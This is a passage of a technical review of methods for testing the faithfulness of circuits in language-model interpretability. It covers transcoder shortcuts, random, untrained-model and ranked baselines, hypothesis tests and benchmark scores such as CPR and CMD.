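The original model does not treat $p$ specially. The transcoder learned to do so because its sparsity penalty favors solutions with fewer active features, and the normal solution needs three for this input while the memorized solution needs one. How strongly the transcoder memorized $p$ depended on the amount of repetition multiplied by the strength of the penalty.

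To see how this would distort a graph, suppose that $\lambda = 1$, $b = 2$, and no other feature is involved. For the input $p$, the feature's activation is 3 − 2 = 1, so the output is correct. A graph would trace the first output number equally to the first three inputs, although in the original model it depends only on the first. If the second input is changed to 0, the original model returns (1, 0, 1, 0, …), but the transcoder's feature turns off, so the transcoder returns only zeros.

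The error cannot be seen on the prompt itself, because both models give the same answer and the graph has no error node, but an intervention reveals it. Olah also tried to prevent the error during training by penalizing differences between the Jacobians of the transcoder and the original. In the toy model, this removed the memorized feature but slightly distorted some others. Olah calls the work very preliminary and does not expect an exact match to be the right target for real models, because superposition probably blurs their Jacobians.

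Transcoders can depart only so far from the original model, because they have to match its MLP output at every layer. Cross-layer transcoders have more freedom than single-layer ones, as the Copenhagen example suggested, and could even skip a step of reasoning. Suppose a model uses "Dallas" to retrieve "Texas", then uses "Texas" in a later layer to retrieve "Austin". A single "Dallas" feature could write "Texas" to the first layer's output and "Austin" to the second's. Both outputs would match the original model's, and the sparsity penalty would be lower because only one feature would be active. But the graph would contain a direct edge from "Dallas" to "Austin", and changing "Texas" to another state in the replacement model would not affect the answer.

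*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* reports this kind of shortcut in a toy model with a known mechanism, which calculates Boolean (true-or-false) functions in several steps. The transcoder replaced the multi-step circuit with a sum of one-step circuits that produced the same behavior. It is unclear how often this happens in language models, but it does not happen every time. Anthropic's graph of Claude 3.5 Haiku contained the "Texas" step, and Ameisen and colleagues report that they could manipulate it.

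Intervening on many nodes at once is a less reliable way to detect unfaithfulness. A reader commenting on *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* warns that, in a large graph, one can get almost any result while keeping very few nodes, by choosing the ablated nodes so that their effects cancel in the right way. The reader recommends ablating nodes at random instead of removing the whole set each time.

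### Effects that serve no purpose

Even a correctly predicted effect may not be part of a useful mechanism. With superposition, some features are connected merely because their vectors overlap in the residual stream. Researchers call these connections interference weights if they are irrelevant or harmful to the model's performance. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) write in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* that avoiding them was the main reason for studying graphs of single prompts. Such a graph leaves out connections from inactive features, but interference between active ones remains.

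In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) found clear examples in a trained one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters. They rewrote it as about 331 million direct connections between tokens, positions, transcoder features and logits. The strongest direct connection from the token "IN" to the output promotes "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. Whenever this connection affects the output, it makes the prediction worse.

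The researchers gave each connection two scores. Its effectiveness estimates how much removing it would change the output probabilities. Its helpfulness is the average increase in the model's prediction loss when they remove it, so a harmful connection has a negative score. For a connection with weight $w$ from a source with activation $s$ to the logit of token $j$, which has probability $p_j$,

$$\text{effectiveness} = \tfrac{1}{2}\, w^2\; \mathbb{E}\!\left[s^2\, p_j (1 - p_j)\right],$$

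where $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over the data. The probability makes a large difference. With $s = 1$, a weight of 5 to a token with a probability of 0.0001 has an effectiveness of about 0.001. A weight of only 1 to a token with a probability of 0.3 scores about 0.1. Large weights can therefore be almost irrelevant. The connection from "IN" to "utions" was about a thousand times less effective than the strongest connections from the same token. Ranking by effectiveness put plausible continuations such as "T" and "E" at the top.

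Across the whole model, the most effective connections were overwhelmingly helpful, but helpful and harmful ones were mixed in the middle of the range. In a random sample, 47.6% of connections had a positive average helpfulness. Turner and colleagues found that removing the least effective 70% of connections raised the loss by only 0.01 nats, compared with a total loss of 3.38. That still left roughly 100 million connections, which is far from simple for a one-layer model.

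An ablation can confirm an edge in an attribution graph without showing that the model learned anything useful there. For example, removing the connection from "IN" to "utions" would lower the "utions" logit, but this would not show that the connection is useful. Helpfulness could show this, but it is an average over many texts, and a single connection typically helps on some tokens and hurts on others. Turner and colleagues needed a billion tokens to estimate helpfulness for their sample, whereas an attribution graph describes one prompt.

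## Random baselines: what it means to beat chance

Even if ablating a circuit changes the model's output, ablating other nodes might change it just as much. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024) point out in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* that the faithfulness Wang and colleagues reported for their name-completion circuit is hard to judge without a reference point. Random sets of nodes or edges can provide one. But "better than chance" is a statistical claim whose meaning depends on the score, the pool the random sets are drawn from, the properties they share with the circuit, and the number of draws.

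### Where the random sets come from

Suppose a model has 25,000 edges, 50 of which matter for some task, and the score of a set of edges depends only on how many of those 50 it contains. A random set of 625 edges, 2.5% of the model, contains 1.25 of the important edges on average, and about 28% of such sets contain none. A circuit of 625 edges that includes only 5 of the important ones beats about 99% of the random sets, even though it misses 90% of the important edges.

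The same circuit looks much worse against random sets from a smaller pool:

| Pool | Edges in the pool | Important edges in the pool | Average in a random set of 625 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole model | 25,000 | 50 | 1.25 |
| Edges between parts active on the prompt | 5,000 | 50 | 6.25 |
| Pruned graph | 1,000 | 45 | 28 |

The circuit has 5 important edges, slightly fewer than the average random set from the active part of the model and fewer than practically every random set from the pruned graph. Beating random sets from the pruned graph would show that choosing the circuit improved on pruning alone. Comparison with random sets from the whole model is a weaker test, because passing it shows only that the search did better than no search.

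For attribution graphs, the strength of a random baseline depends heavily on which features it draws from. The largest CLT for the 18-layer model has 10 million features, of which about 88 are active on a token. If a researcher draws 50 features at random from the whole dictionary, the chance that any are active on a given token is less than 1 in 2,000. Ablating inactive features does nothing, so any circuit with an effect would beat this baseline. A more sensible pool is the roughly 1,760 active feature nodes of a 20-token prompt, and a stricter one is the tenth or so of those nodes that survive pruning.

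Random edges also tend not to form complete paths from the prompt to the output. If a random set keeps 2.5% of the edges, a particular three-edge path survives in about one of every 64,000 draws, so the set may contain important edges and still carry almost nothing to the output.

This helps explain why some circuits beat random baselines by very large margins. Punzo, Cinà and Pezzelle (2026), in *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models*, looked for circuits that distinguish sentences likely to continue with a person ("The bridge was inspected by the") from those likely to continue with a thing ("The bridge was flooded by the"). They added the highest-scoring edges until faithfulness reached 85%, which took 1.74% of the edges in Qwen 3 4B and 7% to 13% in three other models. Random sets of the same size scored 86 to 94 percentage points lower, so the number of edges alone doesn't explain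 why the circuits restored the behavior. But the random sets had little chance of doing well, because even with 13% of the edges, a given three-edge path would survive in only about 0.2% of them.

Shi and colleagues avoid this problem by building random circuits from complete paths. They take random walks from the input to the output and combine the paths until the circuit reaches the chosen size.

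Random sets can also match the circuit on other properties. *Attribution-based diagnostics for single-cell foundation models* (2026) compares gene relationships extracted from a model with a known regulatory network. As a control, it rewires the network at random but preserves each gene's number of incoming and outgoing connections, so a match cannot arise only because a few genes have many connections. *What Topological and Geometric Structure Do Biological Foundation Models Learn?* (2026) uses several increasingly strict controls and calls the choice among them one of the project's most consequential decisions. For circuits, the layer is an obvious property to match, since ablating a node near the output may have a large effect whatever the node does.

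### How many draws are enough

Suppose researchers draw $B$ random sets, and $k$ of them score at least as well as the circuit. The p-value is then

$$p = \frac{1 + k}{B + 1}.$$

The p-value is the probability of ranking at least this high if the circuit were just another random draw. Adding 1 to the numerator and denominator counts the circuit itself as a draw, so the p-value can never be zero. With n random draws, the smallest possible value is 1/(n + 1), which is about 0.048 for 20 draws, 0.0099 for 100, and 0.001 for 999.

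Researchers need more draws when they test many circuits. For 20 circuits, the Bonferroni correction divides the usual threshold of 0.05 by 20, which gives 0.0025. No circuit can reach that threshold with fewer than 399 draws, however good it is.

The p-value also doesn't measure the margin over the random sets. Beating all 100 of them gives the same p-value whether the margin is one point or ninety.

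Researchers find circuits by searching, which also makes them hard to compare fairly with randomly drawn sets of edges. Suppose a researcher scores 1,000 random sets of edges, calls the best one a circuit, and compares it with 100 new random sets on the same prompts. That circuit has a 91% chance of beating all 100, even if no edge matters more than any other. Testing on new prompts, as Punzo and colleagues did, removes wins that depend on quirks of the original prompts, but it doesn't show what the same search would find in a model with no relevant mechanism.

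Random sets are most informative when we don't know how much damage an arbitrary ablation would do. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) tested small sets of attention heads in a model trained from six random seeds. Across 12 conditions, ablating the selected heads almost destroyed performance, while ablating matched random heads had almost no effect. The number of heads removed therefore does not explain the damage by itself.

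### Untrained models and the dead salmon

Comparing a circuit with random parts of the same trained model tests that particular circuit, while running the whole method on an untrained model, with the same architecture but random weights, tests the method. The two tests can give different results, because a search might find a subgraph that reproduces an untrained model's meaningless outputs better than random subgraphs do.

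In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found places in its brain that seemed to respond to the people's emotions. The analysis made many comparisons without correcting for their number, so some looked significant by luck. Méloux and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, argue that interpretability methods make similar false discoveries. They draw on several earlier studies of random networks:

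- Adebayo and colleagues found in 2018 that saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that affect a model's answer, could still look plausible after the weights were random.
- Several studies trained probes, which are simple classifiers that read information from a model's internal vectors, and got high accuracy from randomized vectors.
- Heap and colleagues found in 2025 that SAEs could produce seemingly interpretable features from random transformers.
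- Exhaustive searches of toy networks found many incompatible explanations for the same behavior, including in random networks.

Some of these findings have drawn replies. *A Note about: Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values* (2018) traces the saliency result to an analysis that ignored the signs of the attributions and included pixels whose attribution was zero by construction. When both problems were corrected, integrated-gradients attributions from the trained and random networks were uncorrelated. Influence scores also ignore signs, so they might make an untrained model's graph look more like a trained model's than it is. A comment in a forum thread about SAEs and the dead salmon relays the view of several researchers that the SAE result is valid but partly due to the automated pipeline that judged the features. This second-hand summary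 is weak evidence.

Other methods have passed the test. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) looks for meaningful features in a model's raw dimensions and repeats the search on untrained versions of three models. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing, the trained models scored between 0.76 and 0.84 and the untrained ones between 0.60 and 0.68. None of the untrained models yielded a coherent feature. The untrained models still scored above 0.5 because random layers preserve similarities between the input vectors, so guessing would have been too easy a baseline. The study used only one random seed per model, so it doesn't show how much the untrained scores vary between seeds.

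Another control keeps the trained model but randomizes parts of the explanation. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) froze parts of sparse autoencoders (SAEs) at random values and trained the rest. These partly random SAEs were only modestly worse than ordinary ones at preserving the model's predictions. A version whose random output vectors could change slightly during training did about as well as fully trained SAEs with ReLU activations, and sometimes better. Accurate reconstruction is therefore poor evidence that an SAE has found the features the model uses.

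### Testing against explicit alternatives

Méloux and colleagues propose running the same method on many altered networks and calculating a p-value with the formula above. They tried this on probes of BERT, an early language model from Google. Probes on every layer predicted the sentiment of film reviews far better than guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on 100 copies of BERT with random weights. For parts of speech, only probes on the middle layers beat those on the random copies. The other layers also contained this information, but much of it was already in the initial token vectors, and random layers preserved it.

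The third test kept the trained token vectors and randomized only the layers. In Pythia-160M, a small language model, the token vectors for place names alone explained about 45% of the variation in the places' coordinates. After the vectors passed through random layers, they explained about 38%. The trained layers did slightly better than the random ones, and the difference was clear by the end of the model. This control separates what the layers learned about geography from what was already in the token vectors.

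Researchers can also randomize a single block, rotate the internal vectors at random, shuffle the labels or use a partly trained model. Each alternative tests something different, so Méloux and colleagues want researchers to report which one they used. They consider beating random networks a low standard, since it doesn't show that the explanation is the only one that fits.

Méloux and colleagues argue that many of the improved interpretability methods are themselves statistical remedies, introduced case by case. This is their answer to the possible objection that interpretability needs better methods, not more statistics. They exempt exploratory work, which generates hypotheses and doesn't test them. They also argue that the tests can need little computation, because 20 draws are enough for a p-value below 0.05 and some controls need only one forward pass.

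The full test would take a lot of compute for attribution graphs, because each random model would need its own trained transcoder. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training a cross-layer transcoder on Gemma 2 9B takes 3,800 GPU hours, so training one for each of 20 random models would take 76,000. The usual faithfulness formula also would not work, because its denominator is close to zero for a model that can't do the task. Researchers would instead have to measure how well the circuit reproduces the random model's whole output distribution.

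### Formal tests of published circuits

Shi and colleagues turned common expectations about circuits into five hypothesis tests and applied the tests to six circuits. Two were built into models by hand, and researchers had found the other four in trained models. Of those four, the circuits for completing names and for choosing a later year are in GPT-2 small. The circuits for induction and for completing variable names in Python documentation ("docstrings") are in toy transformers.

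| Test | Null hypothesis | Which of the four found circuits passed |
|---|---|---|
| Equivalence | The circuit and the full model are about equally likely to do better on an input | None |
| Independence | With the circuit removed, the remaining model's scores are unrelated to the full model's | Induction |
| Minimality | Each edge matters more than most irrelevant edges | Induction; conflicting results for docstrings |
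| Sufficiency | The circuit is more faithful than a random circuit less than 90% of the time | All four |
| Partial necessity | Removing the circuit does more damage than removing a random circuit at most 90% of the time | All four, or all but docstrings, depending on the pool |

In the first three tests, the null hypothesis describes an ideal circuit, so a circuit passes unless the data contradict that hypothesis. A small or noisy sample makes passing easier. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they did not study how often the equivalence and independence tests miss a real departure from the ideal. The failures are more informative than the passes. The name-completion circuit did better than the full model on 24% of inputs, and the other three circuits did better on 3% to 10%, all well below the 40% to 60% range that the equivalence test allowed.

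The minimality test requires examples of irrelevant edges, which nobody can identify in advance. Shi and colleagues therefore add a random path to the circuit, assume it is unnecessary, and measure the effect of removing one of its edges. An edge of the original circuit fails if removing it has no more effect than most of these random-path removals. The later-year circuit could lose about half its edges without becoming less faithful, and the name-completion circuit about 20%. The paper is inconsistent about the docstring circuit. The main text counts it as minimal, but an appendix reports that fewer than half of its edges differed significantly from the irrelevant ones.

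In the last two tests, a circuit passes if the null hypothesis is rejected. With 100 random circuits, it has to beat at least 96 to show that its true win rate is above 90%. Beating all 100 gives a p-value of about 0.00003. This is far below 1/101, but it supports the weaker claim that the circuit beats more than 90% of random circuits, rather than standing out from all of them.

The difficulty of the sufficiency test depends on the size of the random circuits. The two GPT-2 circuits beat random ones with 90% of the full model's edges, and the two toy-model circuits beat random ones with 30%. The GPT-2 result is less impressive than it sounds, because if each edge has a 90% chance of inclusion, a random circuit contains all the edges of a particular 50-edge circuit only 0.5% of the time. Shi and colleagues suggest using this probability as a guide, since random circuits should match a circuit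 about as often as they contain it if that circuit is the whole mechanism. The induction circuit came closer to this ideal than the docstring circuit.

In the partial necessity test, removing each of the four circuits did more damage than removing random circuits from the rest of the model. The docstring circuit failed the test when the random circuits came from the whole model and could overlap with it. Oddly, removing either of the two GPT-2 circuits did more damage than removing every edge in the model when the replacement values came from similar prompts, but not when they were zeros.

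### How the ablation changes the score

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) showed in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* how much the ablation method affects faithfulness scores. Wang and colleagues had tested their name-completion circuit by replacing whole nodes with averages, except at the token positions specified by the circuit, and measured 87% faithfulness. Replacing edges instead of nodes raised the score substantially. Using values from individual prompts instead of averages lowered it, as did ablating without regard to token position. Some combinations gave scores above 100% or below 0%.

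The score also depended on whether the averaging came before or after the division. Suppose a model has logit differences of 4 and 0.5 on two prompts, and a circuit has 3 and 1. Dividing the circuit's average by the model's gives 89%. Dividing separately for each prompt gives 75% and 200%, which average to 138%. Wang and colleagues used the first method, and Miller and colleagues got much higher scores with the second. The scores for individual prompts also varied widely, so the circuit matched the model on average but not on many of the prompts.

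Some of this variation reflects a real difference in what the circuit has to do. Miller and colleagues studied a tiny model, compiled from a known program, that calculates what share of the characters so far are "x". One edge carries only information about token positions, which is the same for every prompt. Zeroing the edge removes that information and breaks the model, while replacing its value with one from another prompt changes nothing, so the edge belongs to the circuit only when the ablation sets it to zero. When Miller and colleagues used the same kind of ablation to define the correct circuit and to search for it, three automatic methods recovered it perfectly.

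Later papers still differ in the values they use to replace nodes. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) uses averages because replacing supposedly irrelevant nodes with values from ordinary training text was a much harder test to pass. Averages are somewhat less rigorous, but the paper reports that they also gave more complete circuits than activation patching.

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) compared keeping only a circuit's edges with keeping every outgoing edge of any component where a circuit edge starts. The looser method raised accuracy by up to 85 percentage points, but it could also make a random baseline almost meaningless. GPT-2 small has about 32,000 edges and 156 components, or roughly 205 outgoing edges per component. A random set of 625 edges therefore has a 98% chance of including at least one edge from a typical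 component. The looser method would then restore most of the model's edges, and a circuit concentrated in a few components might score lower than random edges.

Comparisons between circuits are also sensitive to the method used. *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (Sheng and Fu, 2026) compared circuits from an ordinary transformer and a version with 75% of its weights set to zero. The top ten heads overlapped strongly when a fixed rule broke ties in score, but the overlap fell sharply when ties were broken at random. The overlap between groups of connections was sometimes close to a random baseline.

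### Hand-picked parts of attribution graphs

Ameisen and colleagues deliberately did not test whether the small subgraphs in their case studies were sufficient to produce the model's answers. The subgraphs show the parts that the researchers considered most interesting and often leave out "boring" but necessary features, such as those representing that the prompt is a math problem. Ablating everything outside a subgraph would remove those features and could ruin the answer even if the subgraph correctly described how the model adds.

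This is a good reason not to use a standard faithfulness test, but without one, the selected nodes have no baseline. Ameisen and colleagues suggest studying families of similar prompts and setting aside the features that all the prompts share. Patching in values from a different addition problem would have a similar effect, because the math-problem features would stay active. Researchers could then compare the selected nodes with random sets of the same size from the same pruned graph. The published interventions show that the selected groups affect the answer, but not that they affect it more than other groups from the graph would.

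## Ranked baselines: comparing circuits with the highest-scoring parts

Random sets are often too weak a baseline to separate good circuits from mediocre ones. Bayat Makou and colleagues compared each of 75 circuits with 100 random edge sets of the same size, and every circuit beat all 100. A harder test is to compare a circuit with the parts that score highest on some measure of importance. For a 20-node circuit from an attribution graph, the influence-ranked baseline is the 20 nodes with the most influence on the output.

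A ranked baseline is harder to beat than a random one because the ranking already contains information about the model. In the earlier example of a model with 50 important edges, a circuit of 625 edges beat nearly all the random sets even though it contained only 5 of the 50. Even a mediocre ranking might put 30 of them in its top 625, in which case keeping those top edges would have produced a better circuit.

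The test comparing a circuit with the top-ranked edges has to use a different measure from the ranking. If researchers rank edges by absolute weight and then compare how much of the graph's total weight each set contains, the top-ranked edges score highest by definition. Ablations in the original model avoid this problem.

### The same ranking as method and baseline

Keeping the top-scoring parts is also a common way to find circuits, as in attribution patching. In a study that introduces a new score, the top *k* edges are the proposed circuit and random edges are the baseline, whereas a study of a more elaborate method uses the same top *k* edges as its baseline.

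*From Trait Vectors to Circuits* (2026) uses a ranking in this second way. It builds a circuit for refusing requests with a two-stage method and compares that circuit with the top-ranked edges from a direct search between input and output. With 10,699 edges each, the two-stage circuit preserved refusal on 58 of 64 held-out prompts, and the top-ranked edges preserved it on 33. The direct search also found a circuit that was connected to the input and about as faithful, but it needed 21,605 edges, about twice as many.

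Beating a ranked baseline is weak evidence for a circuit if the ranking is poor. Researchers therefore need to say which score they ranked by, and ideally use the best one available.

### Matched baselines

An influence-ranked baseline contains different nodes from the circuit and usually has more total influence. Suppose a ten-node circuit has a summed influence of 2 and the ten top-ranked nodes have a summed influence of 4. If the circuit does worse, it may contain the wrong nodes or too little influence.

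A matched baseline separates these explanations by holding influence nearly equal. For each node in the circuit, researchers draw a different node from the same graph with nearly the same influence. They repeat this many times and compare the circuit with the resulting sets. If the circuit preserves 80% of the behavior and the matched sets preserve about 75%, almost any nodes with that much influence would have worked about as well. If the matched sets preserve only 20%, the choice of nodes matters beyond how much influence they have.

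A circuit's most influential nodes can be impossible to match. If a circuit contains a node with an influence of 0.9 and no node outside the circuit exceeds 0.5, one option is to include the 0.9 node in every matched set and test only the circuit's other nodes. Like random sets, matched sets should also have a similar spread across layers and be as well connected as the circuit.

### Faithfulness curves

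Which of two circuits is better may depend on the size at which they are compared. Elimadi (2026), in *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way*, fine-tuned GPT-2 small in two ways, one ordinary and one that made it robust to small adversarial changes in its token vectors. On name completion, a circuit needed 512 edges in the ordinary version and 1,000 in the robust one to reach 70% faithfulness, but 16,000 and 2,000 respectively to reach 95%.

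Researchers therefore plot faithfulness against circuit size and use the area under the curve to summarize a ranking. *MIB* (2025), which introduced the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, made this a standard test. The benchmark covers four models, from GPT-2 small to Llama 3.1 8B, and tasks such as name completion, arithmetic and multiple-choice questions. It builds circuits from a method's top-scoring edges at ten sizes, from 0.1% to 100% of the model, and replaces everything outside each circuit with values from a contrasting prompt. If $f(C_k)$ is the faithfulness of the circuit with a share $k$ of the edges, the two scores are

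$$\text{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(C_k)\,dk, \qquad \text{CMD} = \int_0^1 \left|1 - f(C_k)\right|dk.$$

CPR, the integrated circuit performance ratio, is higher for circuits that do the task well, even if they outperform the full model. CMD, the integrated circuit-model distance, is lower for circuits that behave like the full model. If a method's circuits had a faithfulness of 0 at half of all sizes and 2 at the other half, its CPR would be 1, the same as for a perfect copy of the model. Its CMD would also be 1, which is very poor because a perfect copy would score 0.

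The benchmark's random control gives every edge a random score between −1 and 1 and averages the results of three draws. Its CMD is between 0.68 and 0.75 on every task, which is about what a useless ranking should get. If faithfulness stays at 0 until the circuit contains half the edges, then rises in a straight line to 1, CMD is 0.75 and CPR is 0.25.

CMD scores for name completion show how much rankings differ:

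| Ranking | GPT-2 small | Qwen 2.5 0.5B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| Information flow routes | 0.42 | 0.69 | 0.83 |
| Attribution patching | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.01 |
| Attribution patching with integrated gradients | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Exact patching of each edge | 0.02 | 0.49 | not run |

Exact patching did much worse on Qwen than the gradient methods that approximate it, and worse than random scores on a model trained to contain a known circuit. *MIB* suggests that this may be because it is slow and so was run on fewer examples, but also points out that the effects of removing edges one at a time may not predict the effect of removing many together.

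Information flow routes score an edge by how similar one part's output is to the next part's input, without a contrasting prompt. They did worse than the random control on 3 of 11 combinations of model and task. Influence scores also come from a single prompt, so they too may favor parts that behave the same way on the original and contrasting prompts. This could make an influence-ranked baseline easy to beat on a test that uses contrasting prompts. RelP, the gradient method described earlier, uses contrasting prompts. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* compared it with the benchmark's original methods on five Llama 3.1 tasks, and RelP had the best CMD on three and the second best on the other two.

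### Problems with the scores

Both scores give most of their weight to large circuits. Circuits with 50% to 100% of the edges count for half of the total, while those with up to 1% count for about a hundredth, even though the smallest circuits are the ones a person could hope to understand.

*Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) also objects that CMD penalizes a method for correctly identifying parts that push against the correct answer. A good method will give these parts large negative scores. Because edges are ranked by absolute score for CMD, these parts enter the circuit early and lower its faithfulness.

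This can make a ranked baseline easier to beat than a random one. In Elimadi's ordinary GPT-2 model, the top 32 edges by absolute score had a faithfulness of −1.08 on name completion. A random set of 32 edges would usually score close to 0, because almost all of the model would still be ablated. Elimadi suspects that edges with negative effects cause the negative score, but did not test a signed ranking.

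The more faithful of two circuits of the same size can also do worse on held-out prompts. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) ran each discovery method with 30 random seeds per task and compared circuits found by the same method. In one group of pairs where the more faithful circuit did worse, the average gap was 11.75 percentage points. This average doesn't show how often that happens, because it leaves out the pairs that faithfulness ranked correctly.

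### Matryoshka attribution

Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Matryoshka Attribution*, learn a ranking that is meant to work at every circuit size. Each part $i$ of the model has a score $s_i$, which starts at zero. At each training step, the method picks a random circuit size $k$ and calculates

$$\alpha_i = \sigma(s_i + c_k), \qquad \text{with } c_k \text{ chosen so that } \sum_i \alpha_i = k.$$

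The weight $\alpha_i$, between 0 and 1, determines how much of the part's own value to keep, with the rest coming from a contrasting prompt. Training adjusts the scores to preserve the model's original answer. Because circuits of every size use the same scores, each circuit contains all the smaller ones.

In September 2026 the method ranked first on the benchmark's official leaderboard, with an average score of 5.6 against 1.95 for the runner-up. These are evidently CPR scores, since higher is better, and they come from the secret test set. The paper reports results on the public test set, where the method also significantly outperformed every baseline that Arora and colleagues tested.

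Scores from the public and secret test sets should not be compared. For name completion in Gemma 2, *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task* (Nikankin, Arad and colleagues, 2025) reports a CPR of 5.62 on the public set for a ranking by integrated gradients. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports 3.20 for such a ranking on the secret set, which contains names and objects not in the public data.

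CPR averages faithfulness over all circuit sizes, and a faithful copy of the model would score about 1. With a CPR of 5.6, the circuits' logit differences must often be several times as large as the full model's, so the high score doesn't mean that the circuits closely resemble the model. The method is therefore very good at finding parts that favor the correct answer and leaving out those that oppose it.

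In *Slaying the Hydra*, Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026) measured this on the public test set in October. They evaluated Matryoshka's released circuits, made of whole heads and MLP layers, on all 12 combinations of model and task. Their figures imply an average CMD of about 0.92, compared with 0.24 for their own method, JuntaLearner. The benchmark's random control scores about 0.7, although its circuits are made of edges. Matryoshka had the higher CPR, mostly because its circuits overshot the full model, but its faithfulness also rose earlier, which gave it an advantage at small circuit sizes.

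Arora and colleagues acknowledge that CPR has no upper limit and gives too much weight to large circuits. They propose compactness as an alternative, defined as how often a circuit still prefers the correct answer, averaged over circuit sizes on a logarithmic scale. Matryoshka ranked first or close behind integrated gradients on this measure, depending on the units. A version of Matryoshka that trained more often on small circuits beat integrated gradients but had a lower CPR.

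### Backups and other interactions

Ranking parts by their individual effects can put important parts last, even if each effect is measured perfectly. Suppose parts A and B can each add 3 to a logit, but the model uses only the larger of the two contributions. Part C adds 0.5, so the logit is 3.5. Ablating either A or B alone changes nothing, because the other still supplies the 3. Ablating C lowers the logit by 0.5, so C ranks first and A and B tie for last, even though ablating A and B together lowers the logit by 3.

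The top-ranked part, C, preserves only a seventh of the logit by itself, while A preserves six sevenths. A circuit containing only A would easily beat this ranked baseline, but mainly because the ranking is bad.

When parts are restored one at a time in a fully ablated model, A and B score highest, with 3 each. But A and B duplicate each other, so restoring both still gives a logit of 3. Restoring A and C gives 3.5, so the two highest-scoring parts are not the best pair.

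Influence scores have a related weakness, although they do not depend on ablating one part at a time. An influence ranking cannot include a backup that is inactive until another part fails, because that backup has no node in the attribution graph.

Vaidyanathan and colleagues compare backups to a standard puzzle about causation. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock breaks it. If Suzy had not thrown, Billy's rock would have broken the bottle anyway, so her throw seems to make no difference. But if we hold fixed the fact that Billy's rock never hit the bottle, her throw does make a difference.

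The researchers applied the same idea to GPT-2's name-completion circuit. Scored in the usual way, the name mover heads had an effect of 0.14 and their backups 0.74. Holding selected later parts at their original values, so that they could not compensate, raised the name movers' score to 1.16 and lowered the backups' to 0.60.

Testing every combination of heads would take far too long, so JuntaLearner learns which sets to try:

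1. Draw several sets of heads, favoring heads that have done well so far.
2. Replace each set's values with those from a contrasting prompt. Optionally, hold some later heads at their original values.
3. Measure how much the logit difference falls, and make heads from the most damaging sets more likely to be drawn again.
4. Gradually reduce the size of the sets, to separate the important heads from those that merely accompanied them.

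Vaidyanathan and colleagues tested the resulting rankings on five tasks in each of three models. They measured faithfulness, how much removing the circuit damages the task ("kill"), and that damage minus the average damage to other tasks ("net"). They averaged each measure over circuit sizes on a logarithmic scale and gave no credit for values above 1.

| Ranking | Faithfulness | Kill | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
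| JuntaLearner, one setting per model | 0.59 | 0.65 | 0.48 |
| Exact patching of each head, signed | 0.59 | 0.64 | 0.47 |
| Exact patching of each head, absolute | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.40 |
| Matryoshka attribution | 0.58 | 0.55 | 0.36 |
| Integrated gradients, signed | 0.48 | 0.51 | 0.29 |
| Integrated gradients, absolute | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.20 |

JuntaLearner scores clearly higher than the gradient methods but almost the same as patching one head at a time and keeping the signs. Keeping the signs improved the exact ranking by 0.07 to 0.09, while learning from sets of heads added at most 0.01. A version of JuntaLearner tuned separately for each model, task and measure scored higher (0.61, 0.67 and 0.54), but this tuning makes the comparison with fixed baselines less even.

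Starting with large sets and shrinking them improved every score on all three models, compared with training on single heads throughout. Holding all eligible later heads at their original values, the technique from the rock-throwing example, lowered all three scores on GPT-2 and Llama 3.1 8B. On Qwen3 1.7B, it improved the net score but reduced the other two. JuntaLearner is also faster than patching every head on large models. On the slowest Llama task, it took about 15 minutes, compared with 97 for patching.

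Matryoshka's training ablates the parts outside the circuit, as a faithfulness test does, while JuntaLearner's training ablates the circuit itself, as a kill test does. Each method does best on the measure closest to its training, so one score can't show which is better overall.

### Selecting a connected circuit

After scoring the edges, researchers have to choose which to keep. The *k* highest-scoring edges may include an edge into a head but none out of it, and that edge counts toward *k* without carrying anything to the output. The benchmark's greedy algorithm avoids this by working backwards from the output, adding the highest-scoring edges that connect to the parts already chosen. However, an early choice can rule out a better combination later.

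Nikankin and colleagues replaced the greedy search with integer linear programming, which finds the best selection under fixed rules. Let $x_e$ be 1 if the circuit includes edge $e$ and 0 if it doesn't, and let $a(e)$ be the edge's score. The program maximizes

$$\sum_e a(e)\,x_e \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_e x_e \le k.$$

The circuit must also include the input and the output, and every other part it uses needs at least one incoming and one outgoing edge, so that every edge lies on a complete path from input to output. For CMD, a minimum share of the edges must also have positive scores.

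The gains were small. On the public test set, CMD for name completion improved from 0.031 to 0.029 in GPT-2 small but worsened from 0.066 to 0.076 in Gemma 2. In early experiments, the program found circuits with much higher total scores than the greedy search did, but faithfulness hardly improved. Nikankin and colleagues conclude that the edge scores are inaccurate. Interactions could also explain the result, because adding the scores of A and B counts the same contribution twice.

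The scores were also somewhat unstable. Across ten resamples of the training prompts, 9.1% of the edge scores for name completion in GPT-2 small changed sign. Removing these edges improved CPR on several tasks but often made CMD much worse. Another team in the 2025 shared task averaged the scores from four methods. For name completion in GPT-2 small, this raised CPR on the secret set from 1.85 with integrated gradients alone to 2.43. Arad and colleagues recommend such combinations as a promising direction.

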